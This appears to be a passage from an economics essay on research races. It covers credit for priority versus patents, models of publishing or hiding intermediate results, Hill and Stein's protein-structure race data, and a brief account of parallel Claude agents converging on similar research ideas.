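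A planner would divide the scientists slightly more evenly between the two methods. Suppose a lone scientist with the right method would need 24 months on average, and the chance of success in any month doesn't depend on the time already spent. With six scientists on A and three on B, discovery takes an average of 5.3 months when one of the methods is right. Moving one scientist from A to B would cut this to 5.2 months. No scientist on A would volunteer to move, because doing so would lower their own chance of credit from 10 percent to 7.5 percent.

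So the same race can spread scientists across methods and still leave too many of them on one method. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different comparisons. Kitcher compares scientists who seek credit with scientists who each follow the most promising method, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare competing groups with a planner. The spread also depends on how hard it is to take up a different method. Here, method B is as easy to take up as method A, and scientists who choose it give up only the better odds of being right. If learning method B took a year, fewer scientists would switch to it.

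Credit does not always lead scientists to divide their work well, even when institutions can adjust how they award it. Bergstrom and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Oren found cases in which seemingly unfair credit improves the division of labour. One example of such credit is the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists receive more recognition than others for similar work. Kleinberg and Oren also found cases that no adjustment to credit could fix.

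Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, study two firms that can switch between a traditional and an innovative method as they learn whether the innovative one works. The firms make the same choices as they would if they acted together as a cartel when they are equally able to exploit a good innovative method, but not when their abilities differ. Rivalry therefore doesn't always distort the choice of method, but equal ability is a strong assumption, and what is best for a cartel may not be best for society.

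### Parallel AI agents

Groups may also choose similar projects because they think alike. Researchers can test this with AI research agents by running several copies of one model and varying the instructions each copy receives.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the AI company's language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model using guidance from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the capable model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23.

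The experimenters gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents could read one another's findings and share code. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Without separate directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than the same number of agents given different starting points. Their score was still almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69, according to Anthropic.

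Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment more fully in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used Claude to sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, then used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the agents were spread across them. Entropy is zero when all nine agents use the same family and about 3.2 bits when each uses a different one. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Agents with assigned directions stayed more spread out.

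The comparison used only one team of nine in each condition, so some of the difference in scores could be luck. The starting directions may also have helped by suggesting good ideas, not just different ones. Because the agents could read one another's findings, those without directions may have converged partly by copying early successes.

Another test suggests that copying was not the only cause. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents started work, when there were no results to copy. The pool was still heavily skewed toward a few directions, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. The finding is preliminary, and they did not test it at full scale.

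The agents weren't competing for a prize, so Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation doesn't apply to them. A more likely reason is that copies of one model have the same training and tend to pursue the same ideas. Rewarding each agent for being first might have led some of them to try something else, as it does for Kitcher's scientists. Assigning directions had much the same effect and took almost no effort, but it was possible only because one experimenter controlled the whole team.

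Human teams are likely to be less alike than copies of one model, since their members have different training, equipment and experience. The size of the effect in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much human groups overlap. It may be a better guide for laboratories that hand much of their research to AI agents, because two laboratories using the same model could pursue nearly the same ideas even without knowing about each other's work.

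## How does science's reward for being first differ from a patent?

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for a number of years, while scientific priority carries no such right. Merton argued in 1957 that a scientist gains credit for a finding only by giving it away, since colleagues can't recognize a discovery they haven't seen. Both rewards go to whoever is first, so both can start a race. The two rewards differ in who can use the result afterwards and in how much the groups tell one another during the race, which affects how much work they duplicate.

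Merton also tried to explain why scientists care so much about who was first, when the knowledge is the same whoever gets the credit. He thought that science would suffer if it kept giving credit to the wrong people. Barba Navaretti and colleagues object that he leaves unclear how it would suffer. Building on papers by Partha Dasgupta and Paul David from 1987 and 1994, they argue that society uses credit to reward people whose work it can't supervise, and that credit motivates these people only if they can rely on getting it.

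### Why the first group gets the credit

If a scientist has nothing to show after two years of paid work on a hard problem, the funder can't tell whether the scientist was lazy or unlucky. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, notes that an employer can check whether researchers turn up at the laboratory and give their lectures, but not much more. If funders paid for effort, anyone could slack and claim to have worked hard. But other scientists can check a published result, so the reward has to depend on results. Barba Navaretti and colleagues give this as one reason why a scientist who fails gets sympathy but not admiration, however hard the problem was.

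David explains why the reward goes only to the first result by comparing research with mining. A mine owner will pay as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper that exactly repeats the first is worth much less, though it helps to confirm the finding.

Rewarding the runner-up is also difficult in practice. Once the winner has announced an answer, it is often hard to tell how close the others were, and a loser could copy the answer and claim to have found it independently. Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast this with tennis tournaments, which can pay players according to how far they got.

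A scientist has to publish a finding to get credit for it, so other people can use it and check it for mistakes. Some of them may have skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks, and can put the finding to better use. David adds that openness reduces excess duplication, since groups can see what others have already done.

The argument depends on what people can't observe or write into a contract. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that if everyone could observe everything and contracts could cover every eventuality, three arrangements would work equally well. The government could do the research itself, inventors could own and sell their findings, or the state could subsidize research that anyone may use.

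### What it costs to reward only the winner

A scientist whose only reward was credit for winning would bear all the risk of losing. Borrowing would not solve this, because a lender can't supervise the work and would worry that borrowers might slack off and then default. Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that scientists need some pay whether they win or lose. In practice, a university pays a fixed salary for teaching, and success in research brings promotions and awards as well. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom they quote, called this fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident".

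In the race models, a salary also works like a grant that covers part of the cost of entry, so more groups may join a race than would for the credit alone.

Dasgupta and David also describe harms caused by the race itself. Because scientists care who makes a discovery, the race can distort which problems they work on and when they start. It can also make them careless. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who weigh the benefit of spending longer improving a project against the risk that someone else will publish first. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors and become the most rushed.

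Of the priority reward's drawbacks, secrecy about unfinished work matters most for duplication. Two laboratories with data useful to each other would both make faster progress by exchanging it. But each would do even better by receiving the other's data and keeping its own, so neither shares if they expect to deal with each other only once. Dasgupta and David argue that repeated dealings and strong norms among scientists reduce many such problems. These seem least likely to help when one discovery matters more to a scientist's career than all future cooperation.

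### How much of the argument is proved

Barba Navaretti and colleagues call their account of incentives informal, though it draws on formal contract theory. The standard result they use assumes a funder who doesn't mind risk and a researcher who does. If the work is very risky or the researcher strongly dislikes risk, the best contract is close to a fixed fee. Otherwise, it gives the researcher nearly all the value the work produces. Dasgupta and Maskin also prove formally that rival groups choose projects that are too similar. Barba Navaretti and colleagues don't prove that giving everything to the winner is the best way to reward scientists.

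One of their premises is also weaker than it looks. They acknowledge that people sometimes know how far behind the losers were, because word of half-finished work gets around. Dated records can also rule out copying, as Leiden's deposit date did in the protein race. *Race to the bottom*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that several journals have adopted "scoop protection policies" to reduce unhealthy competition.

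Dasgupta and David conclude in their 1994 paper that the norms of open science can't allocate research effort in the best possible way, but serve the long-run growth of knowledge well with whatever money society is willing to provide. They consider the same norms unsuitable for making the most profit from existing knowledge. They also warn that the system may be more fragile than people think, especially if public funding falls.

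### Patents and priority compared

| | Patent | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | Profit from exclusive use or from licences | Recognition, which can lead to promotions, grants and prizes |
| Who may use the result | The holder and those it licenses, until the patent expires | Anyone |
| What the runner-up gets | Usually no patent, and perhaps a bill for using its own invention | Less credit, though often some citations and a salary |
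| When disclosure happens | After the group has applied for protection | When the group publishes its claim |
| Tools, data and maintenance | Paid for if customers will buy them | Dependent on salaries, grants or goodwill |

How much a patent earns depends on sales. A company that finds a profitable use for an old scientific principle can earn a great deal, while the person who discovered the principle gets none of the money. Scientific credit depends on what other scientists think of the work. According to David, this encourages researchers to choose problems whose answers will help their colleagues.

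A patent also limits the use of knowledge that could be shared at almost no cost. Barba Navaretti and colleagues accept this loss in return for getting the research done, but the limit can cause further duplication. When a patent application reveals how a product works, rivals may look for another way to make the same thing. They have much less reason to do this if the original method is free.

The two rewards can conflict within one organization. The Bell Laboratories group that discovered the transistor in December 1947 wanted to understand it better before filing patents. But the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, also wanted to publish to establish their scientific priority. Bell filed the first patent application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months in all, until just before the inventors' paper came out. During those months, other organizations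 might have been working on a problem Bell had already solved.

Many scientists employed by firms want to publish, but publication can help a firm's competitors. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, treat this conflict as something firms and their scientists negotiate. The dividing line is therefore not simply between universities and companies. Barba Navaretti and colleagues group secret military laboratories with commercial ones because the military laboratories don't share their findings, even though the public pays for them.

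Some people have proposed keeping only one of the two systems. In the 1940s, the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi suggested abolishing patents and rewarding inventors from public funds, so that anyone could use their inventions. Barba Navaretti and colleagues reject keeping only one system, arguing that nobody can measure the value of different kinds of knowledge well enough to rely on it, and that having two leads to a wider range of projects.

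Neither system is good at funding upkeep. David writes that science systematically provides too little of the documentation and annotation that public databases need to stay accurate and up to date. This is probably because science credits whoever is first, and someone who spends five years correcting a dataset's errors has no claim comparable to that of the person who released it. A company may pay for that work if its customers demand it, but a free dataset has no paying customers.

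### Whether to publish half an answer

Most large problems have intermediate steps, and a group that solves one of these steps must decide whether to publish it. For *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition*, Jiang, Thursby and Thursby (2012) interviewed scientists in fields including molecular biology, computer science and mathematics, and found that these fields differ in how they disclose results. A later study by the three and Haeussler used a survey of 1,173 bioscientists. In their summary on the economics site VoxEU, the four argue that a scientist's willingness to share depends heavily on context, such as whether one colleague asks for data or the scientist is presenting unpublished work at a conference.

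Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model the decision to publish or keep a result secret in a race between two firms. The project has two steps, each with its own prize, and neither firm knows whether the first step is possible. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect the first prize, but its rival can then start on the second step too. Or it can keep the solution secret and work on the second step alone. If both firms have solved the first step by the time either publishes, they split the first prize. The first firm to finish the second step takes the second prize.

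Let p₁ and p₂ be the two prizes, H the monthly chance of solving the first step if it is possible, and μ the monthly chance of solving the second. A firm that delays publication for a short time risks losing half of p₁ if its rival catches up, which happens at rate H. In return, it may finish the second step before the rival can start, which happens at rate μ and replaces an even chance of p₂ with the whole of it. Publishing at once can therefore be worthwhile only if

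p₁ × H > p₂ × μ.

Even then, a firm won't always publish. Working on the first step costs money, and the longer neither firm reports success, the more likely it seems that the step is impossible. A firm without a solution eventually gives up. A rival that solves the step shortly before then does best to keep quiet and let the other firm leave. Song and Zhao prove that the model has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which firms publish early solutions, hide later ones and quit if they still have none after a certain time.

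The date when a firm switches from publishing to secrecy follows from the payoffs. Suppose that the rival hasn't solved the first step, and let q be the chance that it will do so before it gives up or the leading firm finishes. Publishing is worth p₁ + p₂/2. Secrecy is worth (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − q/2), because a rival that catches up takes half of everything on average. Secrecy is therefore better if

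q < p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

For example, suppose that the two prizes total $2 million, the first step has an 80 percent chance of being possible, and, if it is, each group has a 10 percent chance per month of solving it. The second step is equally hard. Work on the first step costs each group $40,000 a month, and the second step costs nothing, as in Song and Zhao's model. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the model, and the last row covers a case that Song and Zhao do not analyse.

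| First step's share of the prizes | Group publishes a solution found | Group hides a solution found | Group without a solution quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | before month 11.0 | from month 11.0 to 14.5 | at month 14.5 |
| 67% | before month 9.3 | from month 9.3 to 14.8 | at month 14.8 |
| 60% | before month 7.1 | from month 7.1 to 15.2 | at month 15.2 |
| 50% or less | never | at any time | at month 16.2 |

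In this example, giving intermediate results a larger share of the credit encourages publication much more than it changes when groups quit. If a field gives most of its credit to whoever finishes, a group that solves the first step will keep it secret.

Secrecy also delays the final result. In the 75 percent case, suppose one group solves the first step in month 12 while the other is still stuck. If the first group published, both would work on the second step and one of them would finish after five months on average. Because the first group keeps its solution secret, the average is nine months. The other group spends about two more months, on average, on a step its rival has already solved.

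Song and Zhao also find that competition can make success less likely. If the first step is probably possible but research is expensive, two firms may both quit too soon because they fear they have fallen behind, and a firm with no rival would be more likely to complete the project. In the 75 percent example, adding a second group barely changes the chance of ever completing the project, which is about 75 percent with one group and 76 percent with two, because competing groups quit after 14.5 months while a lone group would keep trying for 28.

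Whether researchers first publish or first keep a finding secret depends on what happens to the finding over time. Song and Zhao contrast their model with one by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which a solution becomes more valuable as its discoverer works on it, so researchers keep it secret until it has matured and then publish it. Bobtcheff and colleagues' model seems to better describe a scientist polishing a paper, while Song and Zhao's is closer to a project that everyone may soon abandon.

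### How secrecy adds to duplicated work

The table shows how much work secrecy wastes by comparing groups that publish the first step immediately with groups that keep it secret until they finish the second. It assumes that both steps are possible, that each group has a 10 percent chance per month of completing its current step, and that no group quits.

| Number of groups | Published at once: arrival (months) | Published at once: total work (group-months) | Kept secret: arrival (months) | Kept secret: total work (group-months) |
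|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 20 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 20 | 6.3 | 37.7 |

With two groups, secrecy delays the result by two and a half months and adds five group-months of work. All of the extra work goes into a first step that the other group has already solved. With six groups, nearly half of all the work goes into a first step that another group has already solved.

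Slow journals can cause a good deal of duplication even in a field where everyone intends to share. If two groups always published the first step three months after solving it, the slower group would still spend an average of 2.3 months on a problem the other had already solved, almost half as long as under complete secrecy.

Secrecy also changes how much time another group saves. A second group brings the result forward by 10 months if groups publish the first step and by 7.5 months if they don't. A sixth group saves slightly more time with secrecy (0.73 months) than with publication (0.67 months), because five secretive groups are still slow enough to leave more time to save. In a crowded field, a funder might save more time by persuading the existing groups to share than by adding another. In this example, five groups that published the first step would finish in 4 months on average, while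 six secretive groups would need 6.3.

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) cites evidence that existing rewards discourage researchers from sharing breakthroughs immediately. It studies how to reward those who do, particularly on online platforms where many people work on one large problem. *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* uses models of discovery to argue that a rule requiring everyone to share may be fair and generally advantageous, so that all scientists would be willing to agree to it. Such an agreement would still need a way to deal with a group that signs it and then withholds its best result.

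Getting groups to disclose failures is even harder. A group that publishes a partial result gets some credit, but one that reports a failed approach mainly helps its rivals. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki point out in *Rewarding Failure* that failed research produces useful information, but firms have no easy way to profit from disclosing it. If one group spends six months showing that a method doesn't work and tells nobody, the next group may spend another six months learning the same thing.

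## How close behind is the runner-up, and how do rivals behave?

A group's expected speed-up depends on how far behind the next group is, but most fields have no record of that gap. Losing teams often drop their projects without leaving a record, and two papers on the same topic may answer different questions. Structural biology is an exception, and Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank to identify 1,611 races, including the one between Irvine and Leiden.

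### How the data bank reveals a race

The bank keeps each deposited structure confidential until the paper appears, or for a year if none does. It also groups together proteins that have similar amino-acid sequences, so Hill and Stein could match rival projects without judging how similar the papers were.

Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if the proteins were at least 50 percent similar, the winner's structure was the first of its kind in the Protein Data Bank, and the loser had deposited its own structure before the winner's became public. According to their *Online Appendix for: Scooped!* (2024), the two teams also could not share an author. The study leaves out near-ties, in which the structures were released less than two weeks apart.

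The races involved 3,279 structures, about 5 percent of the 67,297 in the sample, which runs from 1999 to 2017. But the other 95 percent include many repeat structures of proteins that someone had already solved, so this is not the share of new discoveries that had a close rival. Counting distinct kinds of protein is a better way to estimate that share. The bank sorts its structures into 30,153 clusters at the 50 percent level, each with only one first structure. By that count too, roughly one new structure in twenty had a rival that had already finished.

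Hill and Stein count the team whose structure was released first as the winner. In the 99 races for which they had journal dates for both papers, the papers came out in the same order as the structures 83 percent of the time. If they labelled any winners wrongly, their estimate of the penalty for losing would be slightly too small.

### How far behind the loser finishes

On average, the loser's structure became public 0.36 years after the winner's, a little over four months. By definition, every loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, and the bank makes each structure public within a year of deposit, so the gap could hardly exceed a year. The sample therefore excludes rivals who were two years behind.

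Hill and Stein used the date a team collected its X-ray data to find slower rivals. They found 1,778 teams that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, compared with 979 losing teams that had already deposited one. The slower teams released their structures an average of 2.13 years after the winner.

Losing changed what these teams did, so the world would not necessarily have waited 2.13 years without the winner. They took about 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams that lost after depositing. They put more structures into each paper, and their titles mentioned a protein's function or mechanism more often and its structure less often. The winner had also made their work easier, since they were 8 percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that solves a new structure with the help of a similar known one.

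If the whole 1.4 years was a response to losing, these teams would otherwise have been about nine months behind. But a slow project is also more likely to be unfinished when a rival publishes, so some teams would probably have needed the extra time anyway. Without the winner, the result would therefore likely have come between nine months and two years later. Even this larger sample omits teams that gave up before depositing anything.

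The appendix uses a small model to explain why a beaten team might slow down. In the model, a longer project is worth more and costs more, and the team's share of the credit shrinks with time after the winner's release. In one example, a team with no rival would work for 1 unit of time. If it learns at the outset that a rival has published, it works for only 0.70 units, to limit the loss of credit. If the rival's results also halve its costs, it works for 1.58 units and produces a more ambitious paper. A team may also abandon the project if finishing is no longer worthwhile.

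If a follower slows down, the winner looks less replaceable than it was. This bias is the opposite of the one in the transistor example, so the raw interval between first and second place can overstate or understate how much sooner the winner brought the result.

### What the runner-up loses

Hill and Stein estimated the cost of losing by comparing the teams within each race.

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing |
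|---|---|---|
| Paper published | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6 percentage points lower |
| Journal's impact factor (its average citations per article) | – | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

These comparisons would mislead if better teams usually won. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from top-50 universities (28 percent, against 22 percent of losers). Based on the teams' earlier records, winners would have been expected to receive about 6 percent more citations than losers regardless of who finished first. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, and the two teams' structures were of nearly equal quality.

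Most of the citation loss comes from where the paper appears. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the losing paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but the difference shrank to 4 percent after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Editors at top journals seem reluctant to accept a paper after a rival has released the same structure. Among the losing papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

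The loss of citations also grows with the delay. Papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's lost none, while those about eight months behind lost half. Some of that difference may come from the teams' own decisions about how long to take.

Being first does not always bring the larger share of the credit. A laboratory with a strong reputation received 65 percent of the two papers' citations when it beat a lesser-known one, but a lesser-known laboratory that won received only 46 percent. Scientists on losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34 percent fewer.

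Overall, the winner's paper received 56 percent of the two papers' citations and the loser's 44 percent. Scientists expect the loser to receive a much smaller share. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. The last column of the table covers the races most like this scenario, in which a team lost soon after depositing and at least one of the two papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

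| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists may have had in mind overlap that the data bank can't detect, such as a paper on the same mechanism in a different protein. Only 9 percent of those invited took part, and the people who worry most about rivals may have been more eager to reply, but the differences are still large.

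### What a shared reward does to the race models

When the loser also gets a reward, both rewards give a group reason to enter the race, and the difference between them gives it reason to hurry.

Loury's race, in which groups pay in advance, shows the effect most simply. Suppose that the winner gets W and the loser, which also finishes eventually, gets L. With two groups and no discounting, a group with arrival rate h facing a rival with rate H expects

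L + (W − L) × h/(h + H) − cost.

This race is the same as a winner-take-all race with a prize of W − L, plus an amount L that each group receives whether it wins or loses. In the earlier square-root example, each group's pace is proportional to the square root of W − L, and each spends an eighth of W − L. The table shows three ways to divide 100 units of credit. The middle row uses the survey, in which scientists expected the runner-up to receive 41 citations for every 100 the winner received.

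| Winner's and loser's credit | Each group's pace | Expected time to the first result | Each group's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 1 | 37.5 |
| 71 and 29 (what scientists expect) | 65 | 1.5 times as long | 44.8 |
| 56 and 44 (the measured split) | 35 | 2.9 times as long | 48.5 |

Sharing the credit slows the groups' work but makes entry more attractive. People act on what they expect, so the middle row is probably a better guide to how laboratories behave than the bottom row. If scientists learned the true split, they might race less hard, and more of them might be willing to start a project that someone else could finish first. The exact numbers depend on the square-root assumption and on treating citations as the only reward.

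When a reward shrinks gradually, even a group that is sure to lose has a reason to continue. In the 1983 models, a follower with no chance of the prize quits at once. But a structural biology team that finishes a month behind loses very little. Nearly all the losing teams that had deposited a structure went on to publish it, although by then they had done most of the work.

In Doraszelski's and Hoernig's models, firms slow down when another joins if losing is better for them than staying in the race. Sharing does not normally create that condition here, because a beaten laboratory still has to finish its own paper, and for less credit. A laboratory would be an exception if the winner's structure saved it work worth more than the credit it lost.

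### Rushing before anyone has won

A team can react to rivals long before one of them publishes. In Hill and Stein's model of rushed research, from *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist weighs better work against the risk of finishing second without knowing whether a rival exists or when it started. Their assumptions imply that, when both scientists behave alike, each should stop at the point where

Q′/Q = r + (g/2Δ) × (W − L)/(W − (g/2) × (W − L)).

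Q is the quality reached so far, and Q′ is the quality another month would add. r is the discount rate, g is the chance that a rival is in the race, and Δ is the longest possible head start. W and L are now the shares of the project's value that go to the first and second team. The left-hand side falls as work continues, because each month adds less, so a larger right-hand side means the work finishes earlier.

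A project's importance affects a scientist's timing only by attracting rivals, which raises g. Importance does not appear in the equation itself because an important project is worth more at every date, which gives a scientist no reason to finish sooner or later.

Suppose quality after m months is 1 − e^(−0.1m), the discount rate is 1 percent a month, and rivals start within a year of each other.

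| Chance that there is a rival | Loser gets 79% of the winner's credit | Loser gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 months, 91% quality | 24.0 months, 91% quality |
| 50% | 20.6 months, 87% quality | 12.9 months, 73% quality |
| 100% | 18.0 months, 83% quality | 7.3 months, 52% quality |

Scientists who are certain they have a rival shorten their work by six months if the loser suffers the measured citation penalty. If they believed that the loser would get nothing, they would shorten it by almost 17 months and produce much poorer work.

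To test the model, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting its structure's citations from facts a scientist would know before starting, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers mention it. Structures of proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality here means how closely the proposed structure fits the data and how much detail the data show.

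Four extra races per hundred structures are too few to explain the saving of two months if only the teams in those races hurried, because each would have had to finish more than four years sooner. The recorded races exclude rivals at an earlier stage, but many teams probably also hurry because of rivals that might exist. Scientists in the survey greatly overestimated their chance of losing, which is consistent with this explanation.

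Adjusting for protein complexity changed the estimates very little. The adjustment matters because important proteins might also be harder to solve, which could explain the lower quality without rivalry. In the 2024 working paper, human proteins also attracted more competition than those of other organisms and were slightly less complex on average, yet their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

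A better comparison comes from structural-genomics groups, whose public funders want them to solve a wide variety of proteins. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes one such programme, funded by the US government from 2000 to 2015, that paid laboratories to work through lists of proteins with little pressure to write papers. About 20 percent of structures from structural-genomics groups appear in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of those from other teams. If difficulty alone explained why quality falls as a protein's potential rises, quality should fall just as steeply for both kinds of team, but it fell less steeply for the structural-genomics groups.

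Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. Random assignment makes this the clearest evidence that competition makes researchers hurry, but their answers may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

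Later teams recover most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which usually takes an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this repeat work since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The narrower range would pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures, and the bank held nearly 150,000 at the end of the sample.

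A model that treats a result as either finished or unfinished leaves out this duplicated work, which takes place after the race. The work also affects how one measures arrival time. A rough structure may be good enough for a biologist who wants a protein's general shape, but one designing a drug has to wait for the repair. A rough structure that arrives two months sooner still has value, so the cost of repairs alone can't show that the race was a mistake. Hill told Kellogg Insight that society is in some ways probably happy to bear the cost.

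### What multiple discoveries reveal

Long before there were databases to search for races, people used lists of multiple discoveries to judge how replaceable scientists are. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not. Some people conclude that fame is a poor guide to who made a difference, and that people who want to make a difference should study the discoveries nobody else was close to making.

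A list of multiples such as Merton's can't show how common they are, because it doesn't give the total number of discoveries. His 264 cases would be most of 400 discoveries but only 1 percent of 26,400. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races, six times Merton's count, but these were only about one in twenty new structures. About 15 percent of the losing teams in the data bank never published, even though all of them had finished a structure, so a list compiled from publications would miss those teams.

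The dates on such a list can mislead too. Once the first group publishes, nobody else can make the discovery independently, so the list includes only rivals who were very close behind. Suppose the first group publishes four months after it succeeds, and each rival's chance of making the discovery in a given month doesn't depend on how long it has already worked.

| Average wait for the next group | Share of discoveries that become multiples | Average gap between the two |
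|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 49% | 1.8 months |
| 2 years | 15% | 1.9 months |
| 20 years | 1.7% | 2.0 months |

The recorded gap between the winner and the runner-up is about two months in every case, because it mostly reflects how long publication takes. The share of discoveries made independently by more than one group is far more informative, but calculating it requires also counting the discoveries made by only one group.

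If one new structure in twenty in the data bank had a rival that finished within about four months, and rivals arrive at a constant rate, the average wait for the next group would be roughly six and a half years. That is much longer than the four-month gap in the recorded races. The estimate averages over proteins that many laboratories wanted and others that hardly any did, so it would be a poor guide to any particular protein.

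The true wait may have been shorter if laboratories were avoiding one another's projects. According to Hill and Stein, crystallographers once had an honour system that discouraged them from working on a structure they knew a colleague was pursuing. The system broke down as the field grew. While it lasted, having no rival was weak evidence that nobody else could have done the work, because another laboratory might have started if the first had not.

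How long a single problem stood open gives some indication of how long the next group would have needed to solve it. Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, about twenty years after the work by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley that he built on. If the chance of discovery was constant over that period, the natural guess is that the next person would have taken another twenty years or so. But one case is very little evidence, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 5 years to almost 800. The guess is also too long if more people were working on the problem by the 1940s.

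A long gap doesn't prove that the first discoverer made much difference either. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, 34 years before other scientists rediscovered them in 1900, but hardly anyone used his work in the meantime, so it probably sped up genetics very little. As with tools and structures, his result counts as having arrived only once people could find it and recognize what it was for.

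A near-tie also doesn't prove that the discoverers made no difference. If later discoveries depend on the first one, a one-year lead may bring all of them a year sooner. And two people who succeed at about the same time may have been the only two who were close. Leibniz's work shows that calculus could have been developed without Newton, but not how much later it would have come without either man. In the earlier race between three equal groups that would each need 24 months alone, removing one group delays the result by 4 months, but removing two delays it by 16, which is twice the sum of their separate contributions.

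### Which findings measure a delay or a reaction

A direct test would compare similar projects that differ only in whether one more group joined. None of these studies does that, but some measure part of what it would show.

| Finding | Measures the runner-up's delay? | Measures rivals' reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Losers that had already deposited were 0.36 years behind | Yes, but only in close races | No, because they had little left to change |
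| Teams beaten before depositing were 2.13 years behind | Partly, because the figure includes work they added after losing | Yes, to a published result |
| Teams finished high-potential structures two months sooner | No | Yes, to the competition they expected, if potential had no other effect on speed |
| Researchers in the survey experiment hurried when a project seemed competitive | No | Yes, according to their survey answers |
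| The loser's paper received 44% of the citations | No | No, it measures the reward |
| Scientists overestimated the risk and cost of losing | No | No, it measures beliefs that may affect their pace |
| Merton collected 264 multiple discoveries | No | No |

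## Do builders of alignment infrastructure race, or wait for one another?

A structural biologist who wants credit for solving a protein's structure has to solve it, even if a rival already has, but a researcher who wants a free software library can wait for someone else to write it. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, compares these two kinds of situation. One more group usually brings the result sooner in a race, but can delay it in a waiting game, where each group would rather someone else did the work.

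### What the builder gets

Suppose a tool is worth v to each group that will use it and costs c to build. Whoever builds it also gets a reward, W, that the other users don't get. The builder ends up with v + W − c, and each of the others with v. Every group would therefore rather build the tool itself if W is more than c, which gives it a reason to hurry, but would rather another group built it if W is less than c.

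The builder's own use of the tool is part of v, because another group's version would serve nearly as well. W includes only what the builder gains from having built it. Part of W is credit, which scientists give less readily for tools than for findings. Having users may be worth more than credit, since a group whose benchmark becomes the standard influences what everyone else measures. Funders may also favour a group whose software other researchers depend on.

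*Intrinsic Motivation in Open Source Software Development* (Bitzer, Schrettl and Schröder, 2004) adds the fun of writing the software, p, to a programmer's reward. The rest of the reward is a lasting benefit of g per year from having given the software away, such as standing among other programmers. Anyone for whom p + g/r exceeds c, where r is the discount rate, writes the software at once, whatever the others do.

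Other economists had argued that programmers write free software mainly to show off their ability. Bitzer and colleagues doubt this, partly because most projects are too obscure to impress anyone. In September 2004 a single website hosted 86,873 projects. But that count leaves out any software that many people wanted and nobody started writing.

A group may also build because someone else's tool wouldn't suit it. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, study jobs that one person has to do for everyone's benefit. They point out that an academic might run for department chair just to keep out a colleague with different plans, if having that colleague in charge would be worse than doing the job.

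Unlike a department, which has only one chair, a field can have several versions of a tool. Suppose a group's own version would be worth $1 million to it and cost $200,000 to build. If a rival's version would be worth less than $800,000 to the group, it does better to build its own than to rely on the rival's. Two groups in this position will both build, without racing or waiting, and an outsider may mistake the result for duplication.

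### A simple waiting game

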